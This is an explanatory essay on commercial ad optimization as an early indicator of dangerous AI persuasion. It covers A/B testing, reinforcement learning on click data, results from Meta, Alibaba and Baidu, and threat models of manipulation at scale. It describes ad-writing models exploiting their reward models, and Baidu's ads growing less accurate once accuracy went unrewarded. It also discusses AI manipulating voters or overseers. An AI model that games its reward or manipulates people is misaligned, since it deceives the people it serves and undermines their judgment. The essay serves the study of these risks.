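# Commercial conversion optimization as an indicator of dangerous AI persuasion capability

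## What is conversion optimization, and what would count as dangerous persuasion?

Conversion optimization is the commercial practice of changing what people see, who sees it and when, so that more of them do what a seller wants, such as buying shoes, booking a table or signing up for a newsletter. Advertisers call each such action a conversion. They have long tested versions of an ad or web page against each other to see which gets more conversions. Language models can now write these versions, and some companies train those models on how people respond to them.

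Researchers who study AI risk care about conversion optimization because, if AI systems ever become dangerously good at changing minds, the first signs might appear there. Companies already use it to tune systems on millions of measured attempts to influence people. But the first signs might also appear somewhere else, since a system can sell more shoes without getting any better at changing minds.

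### From an impression to a purchase

When a bookshop advertises on Facebook, each appearance of the ad on someone's screen counts as one impression. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. Google's help page *Clickthrough rate (CTR)* gives the example of five clicks on 100 impressions, which is a rate of 5%. Most people who click leave without buying. A few buy a book, and the shop records each purchase as a conversion. Google's *Conversion action* defines a conversion as any customer action that the business defines as valuable, so the shop could instead count phone calls or newsletter sign-ups.

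Shops care about purchases, but engineers often work with clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) uses the click-through rate as a proxy for the conversion rate, because purchases are so rare that the conversion rate is far noisier. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 impressions bring 2,000 clicks and 40 purchases, and a new ad text truly raises both by 10%. Chance alone typically produces a difference of roughly 65 clicks between two samples of this size, and the 200 extra clicks are about three times that. The typical chance difference in purchases is roughly 9, so the four extra purchases would be indistinguishable from luck.

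To find out whether the new text does better, the shop runs a randomized test, called an A/B test. It randomly shows people either version A or version B, so that, chance aside, the two groups differ only in what they saw. The test ranks the versions, but it doesn't show whether either one sold any books that the shop would not have sold anyway.

Measuring how many sales an ad caused requires a comparison group that never sees it. The extra conversions in the group that does see the ad are the incremental lift, which Google's *Set up Conversion Lift measurement* describes as conversions that "would not have occurred otherwise". Suppose 50,000 people see the bookshop's ad and 300 of them buy, while 250 buy in an equally large group that does not see it. The lift is 50 purchases, or 20%. If the campaign cost £500, dividing by all 300 buyers gives £1.67 per sale, but each sale that the ad caused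 cost £10. Google's *About Conversion Lift* calls this second measure the incremental cost per action.

Withholding an ad from a control group is tricky. According to PPC Land's *Holdout study*, an article in the advertising trade press, early designs showed the control group a public service announcement instead, and the advertiser had to pay for those impressions too. In Meta's current tests, control users go through the same delivery process as everyone else, but the platform removes the ad just before display and shows the next-best ad in the auction. That way the platform's algorithms select both groups by the same rules.

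### The closed loop

A single A/B test gives a single answer. Platforms get much more out of testing when they arrange it as a closed loop, in which people's responses to a system's output shape what the system puts out next. The loop has four steps:

1. Generate variants. A person or a language model writes several versions of the ad, ideally with everything but the text held constant.
2. Show them. The platform distributes the versions among different people.
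3. Record the responses. For an ad these are clicks and purchases. For a sales agent, an AI system that converses with customers in order to sell to them, the record is whether the conversation ended in a sale.
4. Select or train. Selecting means showing the better versions more often and dropping the rest. Training means using the responses to change the model that writes the versions.

The choice between selection and training in the last step matters a good deal for how dangerous the process could be. Selection only finds the best text already written and leaves the writer's skill unchanged, while training changes that skill. If optimizing for sales produces persuasive skill that carries over to other tasks, which researchers call transfer, a language model is more likely to acquire it through training.

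Training on responses usually combines a reward model, which scores text on how well it is likely to do, with reinforcement learning. Engineers can build the reward model from pairs of past ads that differed only in wording, adjusting it until it gives the higher score to the text that drew more clicks. In reinforcement learning, the ad-writing model produces drafts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the ad-writing model so that high-scoring drafts become more likely. This can run for many rounds without showing anyone a draft, which is useful because collecting real responses is slow and uses up ad impressions. Meta trained its ad-writing model AdLlama this way, using click data from past Facebook ads.

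The writer learns to produce text that scores well, but the score is a prediction of clicks, and clicks stand in for purchases. If the score predicts clicks poorly, or clicks don't reliably lead to purchases, the training rewards something slightly different from what the seller wanted.

### What a rising sales figure can contain

Suppose the bookshop's sales go up after a month of this. The delivery system may have chosen a better audience by finding more people who already love novels, or a better moment by moving the ad to Friday evening, when people who had half decided to buy have time to order. The new text may have informed readers about free delivery, which they hadn't known about. Or it may have made people want a book that they would otherwise have passed over, given the same facts at the same time. Only this last effect is persuasion in the sense that worries people, and a sales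 total doesn't separate it from the others.

It is hard to say how much of the commercial gain comes from each. Jake Teeny, a marketing professor at Northwestern University, thinks AI is for now more useful for targeting people with ads than for personalizing messages, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). If he is right, much of what looks like skill at selling could be skill at finding buyers. That skill would still help a propagandist, who also needs to know whom to reach, but it is a different capability from changing a person's mind.

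The distinction is not sharp either. Companies often tune recommendation systems for conversion rate, though these systems only choose what to show and don't write anything. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, report a concern that such systems may have an incentive to shift users' preferences in ways that make users easier to predict. One research group found similar shifts in simulated users, but when Burtell and Woodside wrote, it was unclear whether such shifts also occur in real users.

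### Persuasion and manipulation, attitudes and behavior

Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, and they deliberately leave out intent. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want to convince him of it. The definition suits the closed loop well because the loop can settle on a psychological technique that gets clicks without anyone at the advertising company choosing it.

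Manipulation is the part of this influence that bypasses a person's judgment, for example through deception or false urgency, whereas rational persuasion offers reasons the person can weigh. In practice the boundary is blurry. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, gives the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line. An ad that quotes only the good reviews of a novel is one such case.

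Audiences are not very good at telling honest persuasion from manipulation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 text conversations in which an AI system or a human tried to change someone's mind or win a donation, or just chatted as a control. On policy questions, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the other person's sense that the persuader had made things up. An optimization loop that counts only conversions therefore rewards an honest reason and a trick equally if they sell equally well. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay by a security expert and a data scientist, raises roughly this concern in a forecast about incentives,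 without claiming to measure anything. It predicts that AI companies will profit from manipulating their users on behalf of advertisers.

Attitudes, meaning how favorably people regard something, also differ from behavior, meaning what they do. Laboratory studies mostly measure attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, had participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Advertising platforms mostly record behavior and learn little about what buyers think afterward. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier work found AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated, so neither kind of evidence can simply replace the other. Someone may buy a novel without changing any conviction, or come to like a charity more during a conversation but not donate.

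### Three senses of "superhuman persuasion"

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*). Superhuman persuasion means changing minds or behavior more than the best human persuaders can under stated conditions. Most of the disagreement is about those conditions, and people use the phrase for at least three quite different things.

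**Beating expert humans in one channel.** OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety document for its o1 model, defined "clear superhuman performance" as scoring above the 95th percentile of human responses. Raters compared the model's arguments with persuasive replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their view, and o1 scored around the 80th to 90th percentile. This was a fairly soft test, since it compared the model with Reddit users and measured how persuasive an argument looked. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much harder test, with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI still moved people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In text conversations between strangers, AI is therefore already superhuman at persuasion in this sense, at least compared with the experts tested, who did not include experienced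 salespeople.

**Moving people against their interests or settled views.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its first scheme for tracking catastrophic risks, defined the top level of persuasion as the ability to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a milder version, in which a powerful AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as distrusting a longtime adviser because of false evidence, but could not get them to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. The post argues that this milder power would probably be all such an AI needed. Selling books barely tests either version, because most people who buy a book already wanted something like it.

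**Moving whole populations through scale.** This doesn't require an AI to outperform a good human persuader in any single conversation. The middle level of OpenAI's 2023 scheme required only content about as persuasive as typical human writing, and OpenAI compared its effect to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". If a message reaches ten million voters and changes one vote in 200, it changes 50,000 votes, which can decide a close election. Reach may well matter more than skill, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, exposure to online content tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

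These abilities are not equally dangerous. An AI that beats experts in one channel is dangerous only under further conditions, which mainly concern who controls it and whether its targets also hear the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that rich actors could replace their professional persuaders with AI, and that the companies behind the models could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models will argue. Their results also suggest some limits, since AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points when they contacted participants again five to ten months later.

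The power to persuade almost anyone to act against their interests would be dangerous in nearly anyone's hands. Self-interest is the last thing that stops a voter, an official who holds secrets or an engineer deciding whether to shut down a system from acting on a bad argument. Influence through scale poses an intermediate danger. It threatens decisions settled by small margins, especially when only one side has the tool. It is also the kind of persuasion closest to what advertising platforms already have, since they sell access to large audiences.

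Whether persuasion counts as dangerous also depends on how severe the harm is. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework reserved "catastrophic" for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people. OpenAI has since moved persuasion out of the framework, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. An ad system that persuades people to buy novels they never read is a consumer protection issue, and the harm is far below that threshold.

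### The rival answers

There are four competing views on whether commercial systems are the place to look for dangerous persuasion. One is that advertising platforms will develop it first, because they have the audience, the response data and the money. Another is that selling is a narrow skill, so training a model to get shoppers to click does little to help it change votes. A third is that there is a low limit to how far people can be persuaded, however good the persuader is. The last is that even modest gains in persuasion are dangerous once a single system reaches hundreds of millions of people.

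Some of these positions can be true together. A low limit on how much each person can be persuaded is compatible with a large effect on a population, and anyone who accepts both should worry more about how many people an AI reaches than about how skilled it is. Whether the limit is low is disputed. *Persuasion Tools*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay on how AI could reshape public reasoning, guesses that persuasive ability has lots of "room for growth". The first two positions differ mainly on whether persuasive skill transfers between domains, and training a model on sales and then testing it on politics could settle much of that.

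## Why might advertising platforms get ahead of laboratory persuasion research?

The view that advertising platforms will develop dangerous persuasion first rests mostly on their data. Researchers who study persuasion have to recruit people, pay them and ask them what they think. Facebook and Google show ads to billions of people who came for something else, and then record what those people do. The full argument has six steps:

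1. Platforms record real actions, such as clicks and purchases. Laboratories mostly record survey answers, which cost people nothing to give.
2. Platforms record vastly more responses than any experiment could.
3. The responses keep coming, so a system can go on learning from them, whereas an experiment ends.
4. Platforms hold a lot of data about each person, so a system can learn what works on whom.
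5. Better ads bring in more money, which pays for better models.
6. Companies can keep what they learn to themselves.

Secrecy doesn't make a system any more persuasive, but it could delay the moment when anyone outside the company notices.

### Where the argument comes from

Daniel Kokotajlo made several of these points in 2020, in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on persuasion tools. He argued that some persuasion methods work only after a lot of refinement on the kind of person they target, and that human propagandists never had the data or time for this. An AI system with access to millions of conversations with similar people would have both. It could also learn constantly from the whole population, while older propagandists relied on slow and noisy signals. Kokotajlo was thinking mainly of ideologies, and he expected the larger ones to have more money and data for building such tools.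 He labeled the essay speculation and doubted that the tools would improve suddenly or massively. But he also worried about small gains, and thought a tool that made a group's ideas spread 10% better would be a big deal.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that persuasion suits machine learning because each attempt is short and feedback is plentiful. She named A/B tests of ads as an easy source of training data. Companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and a small share of that would pay for major research projects.

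Her forecast was still modest. She roughly defined highly competent persuasion as an AI having an even chance of becoming someone's most trusted source, when that person knows it may be lying and talks to it for as long as they like. She gave a 15% chance that this would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up". She gave 30% each to AI companions and AI assistants with a strong hold on people's opinions, because she thought that friends and partners influence people far more than brief messages from strangers do. If she is right, a system trained on ad clicks mostly learns the weaker kind of influence.

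Burtell and Woodside worried more about who would hold the power. They wrote that data is already valuable for persuasion "in the hands of AI systems like Facebook's", and that further advances could leave organizations without such data at a disadvantage. They also noted that an AI system can write many messages and pick the most persuasive, much as a politician might choose among speechwriters' drafts. Platforms are unusually well placed to do this because they can check those choices against people's real responses.

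Sam Altman said in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would arrive before superhuman general intelligence. His remark supports only that claim about timing. The full post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, adds that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes" and doesn't mention advertising. In a 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about accidental AI persuasion than about a deliberate takeover. An ad system that discovers a manipulative technique while optimizing for clicks would be one example of accidental persuasion, though the example is not Altman's.

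Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes the opposite order, in which general-purpose models already have the skill and advertisers pick it up afterward. In his newsletter *Import AI 462* (June 2026), he starts from the laboratory finding that AI out-persuades human experts and asks whether the market alone should decide who gets to use this ability. If it does, he expects advertising and marketing to become "far more effective", perhaps to the detriment of everyone else. If only governments had it, they could use it to entrench themselves. On Clark's account, anyone who watched only the ad platforms would notice the ability late.

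### What the volume buys

A standard rule of thumb shows how much the platforms gain from their size. To tell two versions of an ad apart, a tester needs about

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

impressions per version, where p is the share of impressions that get a response and d is the difference between the two versions' shares. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good.

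The 16 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The measured difference between two rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For the test to be this reliable, the true difference d must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², or about 16p(1 − p)/d².

Suppose one ad text gets clicks on 3.1% of its impressions and another on 3.3%, a gain about as large as the 6.7% Meta reported for its ad-writing model AdLlama. With an average click rate (p) of 3.2% and a difference (d) of 0.2 percentage points, the tester needs about 124,000 impressions per version to detect the difference. Now suppose one impression in a thousand leads to a purchase, and the better text raises purchases by the same 6.7%. The difference is only 0.0067 percentage points, so the tester needs about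 3.6 million impressions per version, nearly 30 times as many.

A bookshop that buys 250,000 impressions a month could run the click test in a month, but the purchase test would take almost two and a half years. The shop would be selling different books by then, so engineers rely on clicks.

Neither test is large for a whole platform. Meta (2026) reported that 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in September 2026. If each of them saw just one ad a day, which is surely far too low, Meta could run about 500 purchase tests of this size every day, or nearly 15,000 click tests. What sells novels may not sell insurance, but a model trained on all of these tests could learn whatever their results have in common.

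Laboratories work with much smaller numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues ran nearly 19,000 conversations, which is a lot for this field. If researchers split that many ad impressions between two texts, they could detect a difference in click-through rate only if it were at least about 0.7 percentage points, or more than 20% of the rate, so they would miss a gain like AdLlama's.

But the number of people a test needs falls with the square of the effect size, and a conversation can have a much larger effect than an ad. Distinguishing a 50% donation rate from a 55% one takes about 1,600 people per group. If a technique raised donations from 10% to 50%, around 20 people per group would be enough. A laboratory would therefore be very unlikely to miss a technique with dramatic effects, provided someone thought of trying it.

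Advertising platforms show enough ads to find small improvements and combine them. Detecting a 2% relative improvement in the click-through rate takes about 1.2 million impressions per version, which no laboratory would pay for. Fifty such improvements in a row would multiply the rate by 2.7 if they all lasted and none overlapped. That is doubtful, because people get used to a style of ad. Still, if platforms do get ahead, they will probably do so gradually, with no single result that looks alarming.

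### Personal data, money and secrecy

The argument depends most on data linking ads to purchases, and that data got worse after Apple began to restrict how apps track iPhone users in April 2021. Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Advantage+* how this removed most of the device identifiers that Meta had used to follow people from an ad to a purchase. Meta had to estimate the missing links with models, which took more data than any single advertiser could supply, so advertisers became more dependent on Meta.

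The money involved is easier to see. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier. Ad impressions rose 10%, and the average price per ad rose 14%. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that AI investments were already bringing in substantial extra advertising revenue, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). She also described the company's AI laboratory as building on those gains. Meta expected capital spending of $135–145 billion for the year.

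A cautious investor might not read too much into this, since Meta's capital spending that quarter slightly exceeded its operating cash flow. The gains from AI cover only part of the next round of investment. Li also credited the extra revenue to more user activity, better recommendations and more efficient monetization, none of which requires ads that are better at changing minds.

Because platforms are secretive, outsiders mostly get percentages from earnings calls. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Meta said its ad models and AI-driven understanding of users had contributed to an 8.3% increase in Facebook ad clicks and a 15.7% increase in conversions. A year earlier, according to AdExchanger's *Meta's Q3 Was A Net Win Disguised As A Loss*, the company credited Lattice, a model that predicts how ads will perform, with a nearly 3%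 rise in conversions from app ads. Neither announcement shows how much the wording of the ads had improved, if at all. Meta's secrecy is only partial, since it publishes some of its research, including the AdLlama paper.

### How far ad-making was automated by late 2026

Mark Zuckerberg wants advertisers to enter a credit card number and a business goal and leave the rest to AI. Meta reportedly hoped to make this possible by the end of 2026, but the marketers interviewed for Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) thought it would take much longer.

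Meta had gone furthest in automating ad delivery. In its Advantage+ campaigns, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some ad material, and the system determines who sees which version, where and at what price. When the shopping version of Advantage+ launched in 2022, it could automatically test up to 150 combinations of material. Meta claimed at the time, based on 15 A/B tests, that the shopping version cut the cost per purchase by 12%.

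AI tools for writing ads were catching up. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta began rolling out new tools in June 2026 for making ads, testing them and generating text. Zuckerberg told investors that by October, nine million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI creative tools. He also said that new "end-to-end" tools would help advertisers turn performance data into creative decisions, which comes close to the closed loop.

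Google was moving in the same direction. In April 2026, it said that four million advertisers used Performance Max, its automated campaign type, and that hundreds of thousands used AI Max, a newer product for search ads. AdExchanger's *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features* (2026) also reports that Google planned to switch some older campaign types to AI Max automatically from September. According to Dr. Web's *Google Marketing Live 2026*, Google's Asset Studio generates text, images and video from a written brief, and a one-click test compares the variants and drops the weaker ones. Gautam's *The Key Updates Takeaways from Google Marketing Live 2026* (2026) explains that Google also announced ads inside its AI search results, with messages written by its Gemini models to fit the user's conversation.

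Big brands were much less keen than these numbers suggest. A media director at the agency Deutsch told Marketing Brew that she had not yet found a client willing to let Meta's AI take over its ads. Another agency's clients worried about the legal risks of AI-generated images. The founder of a third agency said that Meta's creative tools consistently did worse than the outside systems he used. The agency Hawke Media ran 60–70% of its Meta spending through Advantage+, but used it mainly to choose audiences and allocate budgets.

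Most of this automation selects among ads without training the model that writes them. Meta did train AdLlama on people's responses, but its announcements about the newer tools mostly describe generating, testing and delivering ads. The fact that nine million businesses use AI tools is therefore evidence of a large supply of training data, but much weaker evidence that anyone is using that data to train more persuasive models.

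### Why the platforms might not be ahead

Purchases are rare and often delayed. Someone who sees an ad for a sofa may buy it in a shop two months later. Google's new metric, Qualified Future Conversions, estimates which searches are likely to lead to a later purchase. Digiday's *Google expands AI Max as automation shifts upstream* reports that Google also wants to optimize for outcomes such as a customer's lifetime value instead of clicks alone. Relying on predictions makes up for the delay, but it reduces the platforms' first advantage, because the system then learns partly from a model's forecasts instead of only from what people did.

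Laboratories may even have better data on beliefs. Barnes warned that people's answers about what they think right after a conversation are a poor training signal, since the effect may fade and people don't always believe what they say. Researchers can partly address this by asking again months later, whereas platforms don't routinely ask at all.

Advertisers and rules also limit what an ad can say. Google lets advertisers set messaging guidelines, for example to keep prices out of an ad, and offers regulated industries disclaimers that always appear, according to Marketing Brew's *Google rolls out new tools to automate even more of the marketing process* (2026). Since October 2026, advertisers have also been able to preview AI-written headlines before they go live, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Advertisers 30-Second Automated Ad Previews* (2026). These controls probably stop many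 crude tricks, but they are less effective against subtle ones, because a person who approves a headline checks whether it is accurate and suits the brand, and may not know why it works. Small businesses seldom have anyone assigned to check ads, and agencies complained to Marketing Brew that Meta often turned on new AI features without asking.

The objection I find hardest to answer on the platforms' behalf, as Barnes's own figures suggest, is that laboratories can buy training data too.

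She calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI. That is as many observations as about 120 of the click tests above, and each chat contains far more information than a click. Researchers also choose which outcome to measure, so they can train directly on political beliefs. The models that have beaten expert humans in text conversations were general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so a system evidently doesn't need to learn from ads first. However, those contests don't show how a model trained on ad responses would have done.

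Simulated audiences, which are cheaper than real ones, may help the laboratories further. In *How LLMs will beat the best human marketers*, Michael Taylor, a former agency owner who now sells a tool for simulating audiences, forecasts systems that test millions of ads on simulated people before a human sees any of them. But someone has to check the simulated people against real ones, and the platforms have the most records for doing so.

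Barnes also doubted that the advertising industry's money would turn into good research. She compared it to the pharmaceutical industry, which is much larger than the AI company DeepMind but did not produce AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The comparison fits advertising badly because Google and Meta both sell ads and build advanced AI models. Either company could combine response data from its ads with paid conversations, and it would then make little sense to ask whether a platform or a laboratory got there first.

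### A test that would separate the views

Researchers could train one copy of a language model on people's responses to ads and a second on paid conversations about politics, spending the same amount on each, and leave a third copy unchanged. They could then have all three try to change people's minds on policy questions that appeared in neither set of training data.

If the platforms' data gives them a lead in persuasion, the ad-trained copy should persuade better than the untrained one, and its lead should grow as it trains on more responses. It should also persuade at least as well as the copy trained on conversations. If selling is a narrow skill, the ad-trained copy will write better ads but do no better than the untrained one on politics. If people are hard to persuade, both kinds of training will soon stop helping. Comparing the copies can't test the view that reach matters more than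 skill, because on that view a mediocre persuader with a billion listeners is dangerous whichever copy persuades best.

The contest itself would be cheap, at about $100,000. If about half the people in each group ended up agreeing with a policy, detecting a difference of two percentage points would take 10,000 conversations per copy, by the rule above. The total covers all three groups at Barnes's rate of about $3.33 per conversation. Getting the ad-trained copy would be harder, because the companies with enough response data to train it would have to take part.

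## How much do ads improve when a model is trained on real responses?

Companies that train ad-writing models on people's responses have so far reported gains of a few percent. The best-documented example is AdLlama, which Meta built for its Text Generation tool. An advertiser enters a line of ad text, the model suggests other wordings, and the advertiser picks up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

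### How Meta trained AdLlama

Before Meta offered advertisers any AI, many of them wrote several versions of an ad by hand and let Facebook find the best one. Jiang and colleagues turned the records of those ads into about seven million pairs. The ads in each pair had the same image, title and targeting settings and differed only in their main text. Each text was in English, was 100 to 1,000 characters long and had at least 2,000 impressions. The text with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner.

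The engineers used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score r. Two scores together imply a probability that the first text beats the second:

P(first beats second) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The engineers also tried a model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, and the ad writer needs accurate rankings.

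On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance, partly because the records are noisy. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 impressions, the better one will record the higher rate only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would often be marked wrong.

Meta then used reinforcement learning to train the ad writer. The aim was to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

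r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's original text, y is the model's rewrite, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that rewrite.

The middle term penalizes the new model π for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally the one that training started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the texts that π writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between π's probability of writing the text and π_ref's. A text that π is ten times as likely to write as π_ref incurs a penalty of about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the writing fluent and discourages texts unlike any in the reward model's training data, which the reward model may score far too highly.

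The last term applies a penalty of α for every token (a word or piece of a word), because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads. The weights β and α set the strength of each penalty.

These penalties only partly worked. The score kept rising during training, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant, probably because the model had started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The engineers therefore had to choose carefully which saved version of the model to use, helped by a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings. The quality of the reward model apparently limited AdLlama's improvement, so the point at which Meta stopped is weak evidence of how much ads can influence readers.

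### The ten-week test

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta ran a randomized test on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained only to imitate good rewrites, some written by a larger AI model and some by human contractors. Both were versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, which was small even then. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total.

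Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than the others (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The estimate is rather imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. It also comes from a regression that adjusts for factors such as the advertiser's industry, budget and earlier click-through rate. Without those adjustments, the two groups' rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%.

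Suppose a bookshop's ad gets a million impressions. Raising the click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3%, as AdLlama did, increases clicks from 31,000 to 33,000, or by about 2,000. Jiang and colleagues did not report purchases, but suppose 2% of people who click buy a book. If the extra clickers buy at the same rate, the shop sells 40 more books in addition to the original 620. If they are half as likely to buy, it sells 20 more. If the true gain is at the bottom of the confidence interval, the shop gets about 200 extra clicks and, at the 2% purchase rate, four extra sales.

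Any shop would welcome 40 more sales from the same number of impressions, but the added influence over people is slight. The gain is one more click for every 500 impressions and one more purchase for every 25,000.

### What the 6.7% includes

The test measured the effect of giving advertisers access to AdLlama, whose suggestions they could ignore or edit. Only about 26% of them had created an ad with AI-written text in the months before the test. If they used the tool about as rarely during the test, many of the ads contained nothing AdLlama wrote, and the gain on ads that used its text must have been larger than 6.7%.

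Some of the gain may also come from selection rather than from AdLlama's writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, which seems right. But more variations per ad also give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, and the best of five texts usually beats the best of three, even if the writer is no better.

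AdLlama beat a small model that imitated good ads, but this doesn't show that it would beat a professional copywriter or one of the much larger general-purpose models that advertisers can now use.

AdLlama also learned in a single round from past ads written by people, and never from responses to its own ads, so it was not quite a closed loop. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training. That would let the model try kinds of ads that no advertiser had thought of.

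### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba trained a model on responses to AI-written text. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren et al., 2025) describes the system, which writes product titles for a large shopping platform. The researchers started with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and a simple prompt. Its titles got 9.83% fewer clicks per view than titles people had written.

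The researchers then had a model write five titles for each of 200,000 products, modeling each title's style on a different successful one. For two weeks, they showed these alongside the human-written titles on 5% of the platform's traffic. This gave them 500,000 pairs in which an AI-written title had beaten the human-written one. They trained the title-writing model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model and makes the winning text in each pair more likely relative to the losing text.

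Noise was again the main obstacle. In an earlier attempt with 50,000 pairs, the trained model's titles beat the human-written ones for only 42.1% of products. So the researchers tested the same titles on a second, identical slice of traffic, and gave a pair more weight in training if the same title won both times. They also gave more weight to bigger wins.

In a two-week test on a million new products, the final model's titles got 4.76% more clicks per view than the human titles. A model that copied the style of a successful title but wasn't trained on responses did 0.6% worse than the human titles. Training on responses therefore seems to have added about 5.4%, which is close to AdLlama's gain.

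The advantage over human titles was much smaller once Alibaba used the system across the whole platform, at 1.11% more clicks per view and 1.02% more revenue per thousand impressions. Perhaps it shrank because shoppers noticed the new titles at first and then got used to them. The human titles were also easy to improve on, because many were long strings of keywords. The AI wrote shorter, more readable ones, and getting clicks by making it clear what a product is involves little manipulation.

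In *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), Baidu went further and rewarded predicted conversions. The reward for each ad combines a prediction of how many impressions will lead to a click and then a conversion with a quality score, which covers length, format, relevance, factual correctness and the avoidance of exaggerated or misleading claims. It also includes a penalty for phrases the model uses too often, because people tire of seeing the same ad. The eight-billion-parameter model writes five versions of each search ad, and training favors those whose reward is above the average of the five.

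In a live A/B test, RELATE got 9.19% more conversions per impression than Baidu's older production model. The older model was weaker to begin with, so this figure overstates the effect of training. A copy of the same base model trained only to imitate successful ads beat the older model by 5.25%, so reinforcement learning added about 3.7% over that copy. This is still the most commercially meaningful of the three results because it measures conversions, while the other two measure clicks.

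Baidu's automated compliance checks passed 94.0% of RELATE's ads and 82.7% of the imitation model's, so RELATE's improvement did not come from lower compliance. But the researchers also trained versions without parts of the reward, and one of these behaved much worse.

Ads from a model rewarded only for length and format had a predicted conversion rate of 0.128% after 150 training steps. Adding the conversion reward raised the rate to 0.450%, three and a half times as high, but the score for correctness, relevance and compliance fell from 0.88 to 0.66, and the diversity score fell by more than half. With the full set of rewards, the predicted rate was only 0.203%.

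These are a model's predictions, and I doubt that the ads with the predicted rate of 0.450% would have sold three and a half times as much. The model writing the ads may mostly have learned to exploit the predictor's errors. Even so, the ads became less accurate as soon as training stopped rewarding accuracy, and Baidu prevented this only because it chose to measure and reward accuracy.

### How well do models do without learning from clicks?

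General-purpose models can already write competitive ads without being trained on real responses. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ads for an invented phone. In the first study, 400 people chose among four one-line ads, two written by people and two by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The AI's ads got 51.1% of the choices, effectively a tie.

In the second study, 800 people each compared a human-made ad with an AI-made one. The ads included images this time, and 59.1% of participants preferred the AI's. The AI did best with appeals to authority (63.0%) and to the product's popularity (62.5%). It had no clear advantage with scarcity (51.5%), the "only a few left" tactic, which participants distrusted regardless of who made the ad.

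This is weaker evidence than the 800 participants might suggest, because the study tested only four pairs of ads, one for each type of appeal. A single good image could account for much of the result for any one appeal. Participants also only chose which ad they preferred, with no money at stake and no option to buy the phone.

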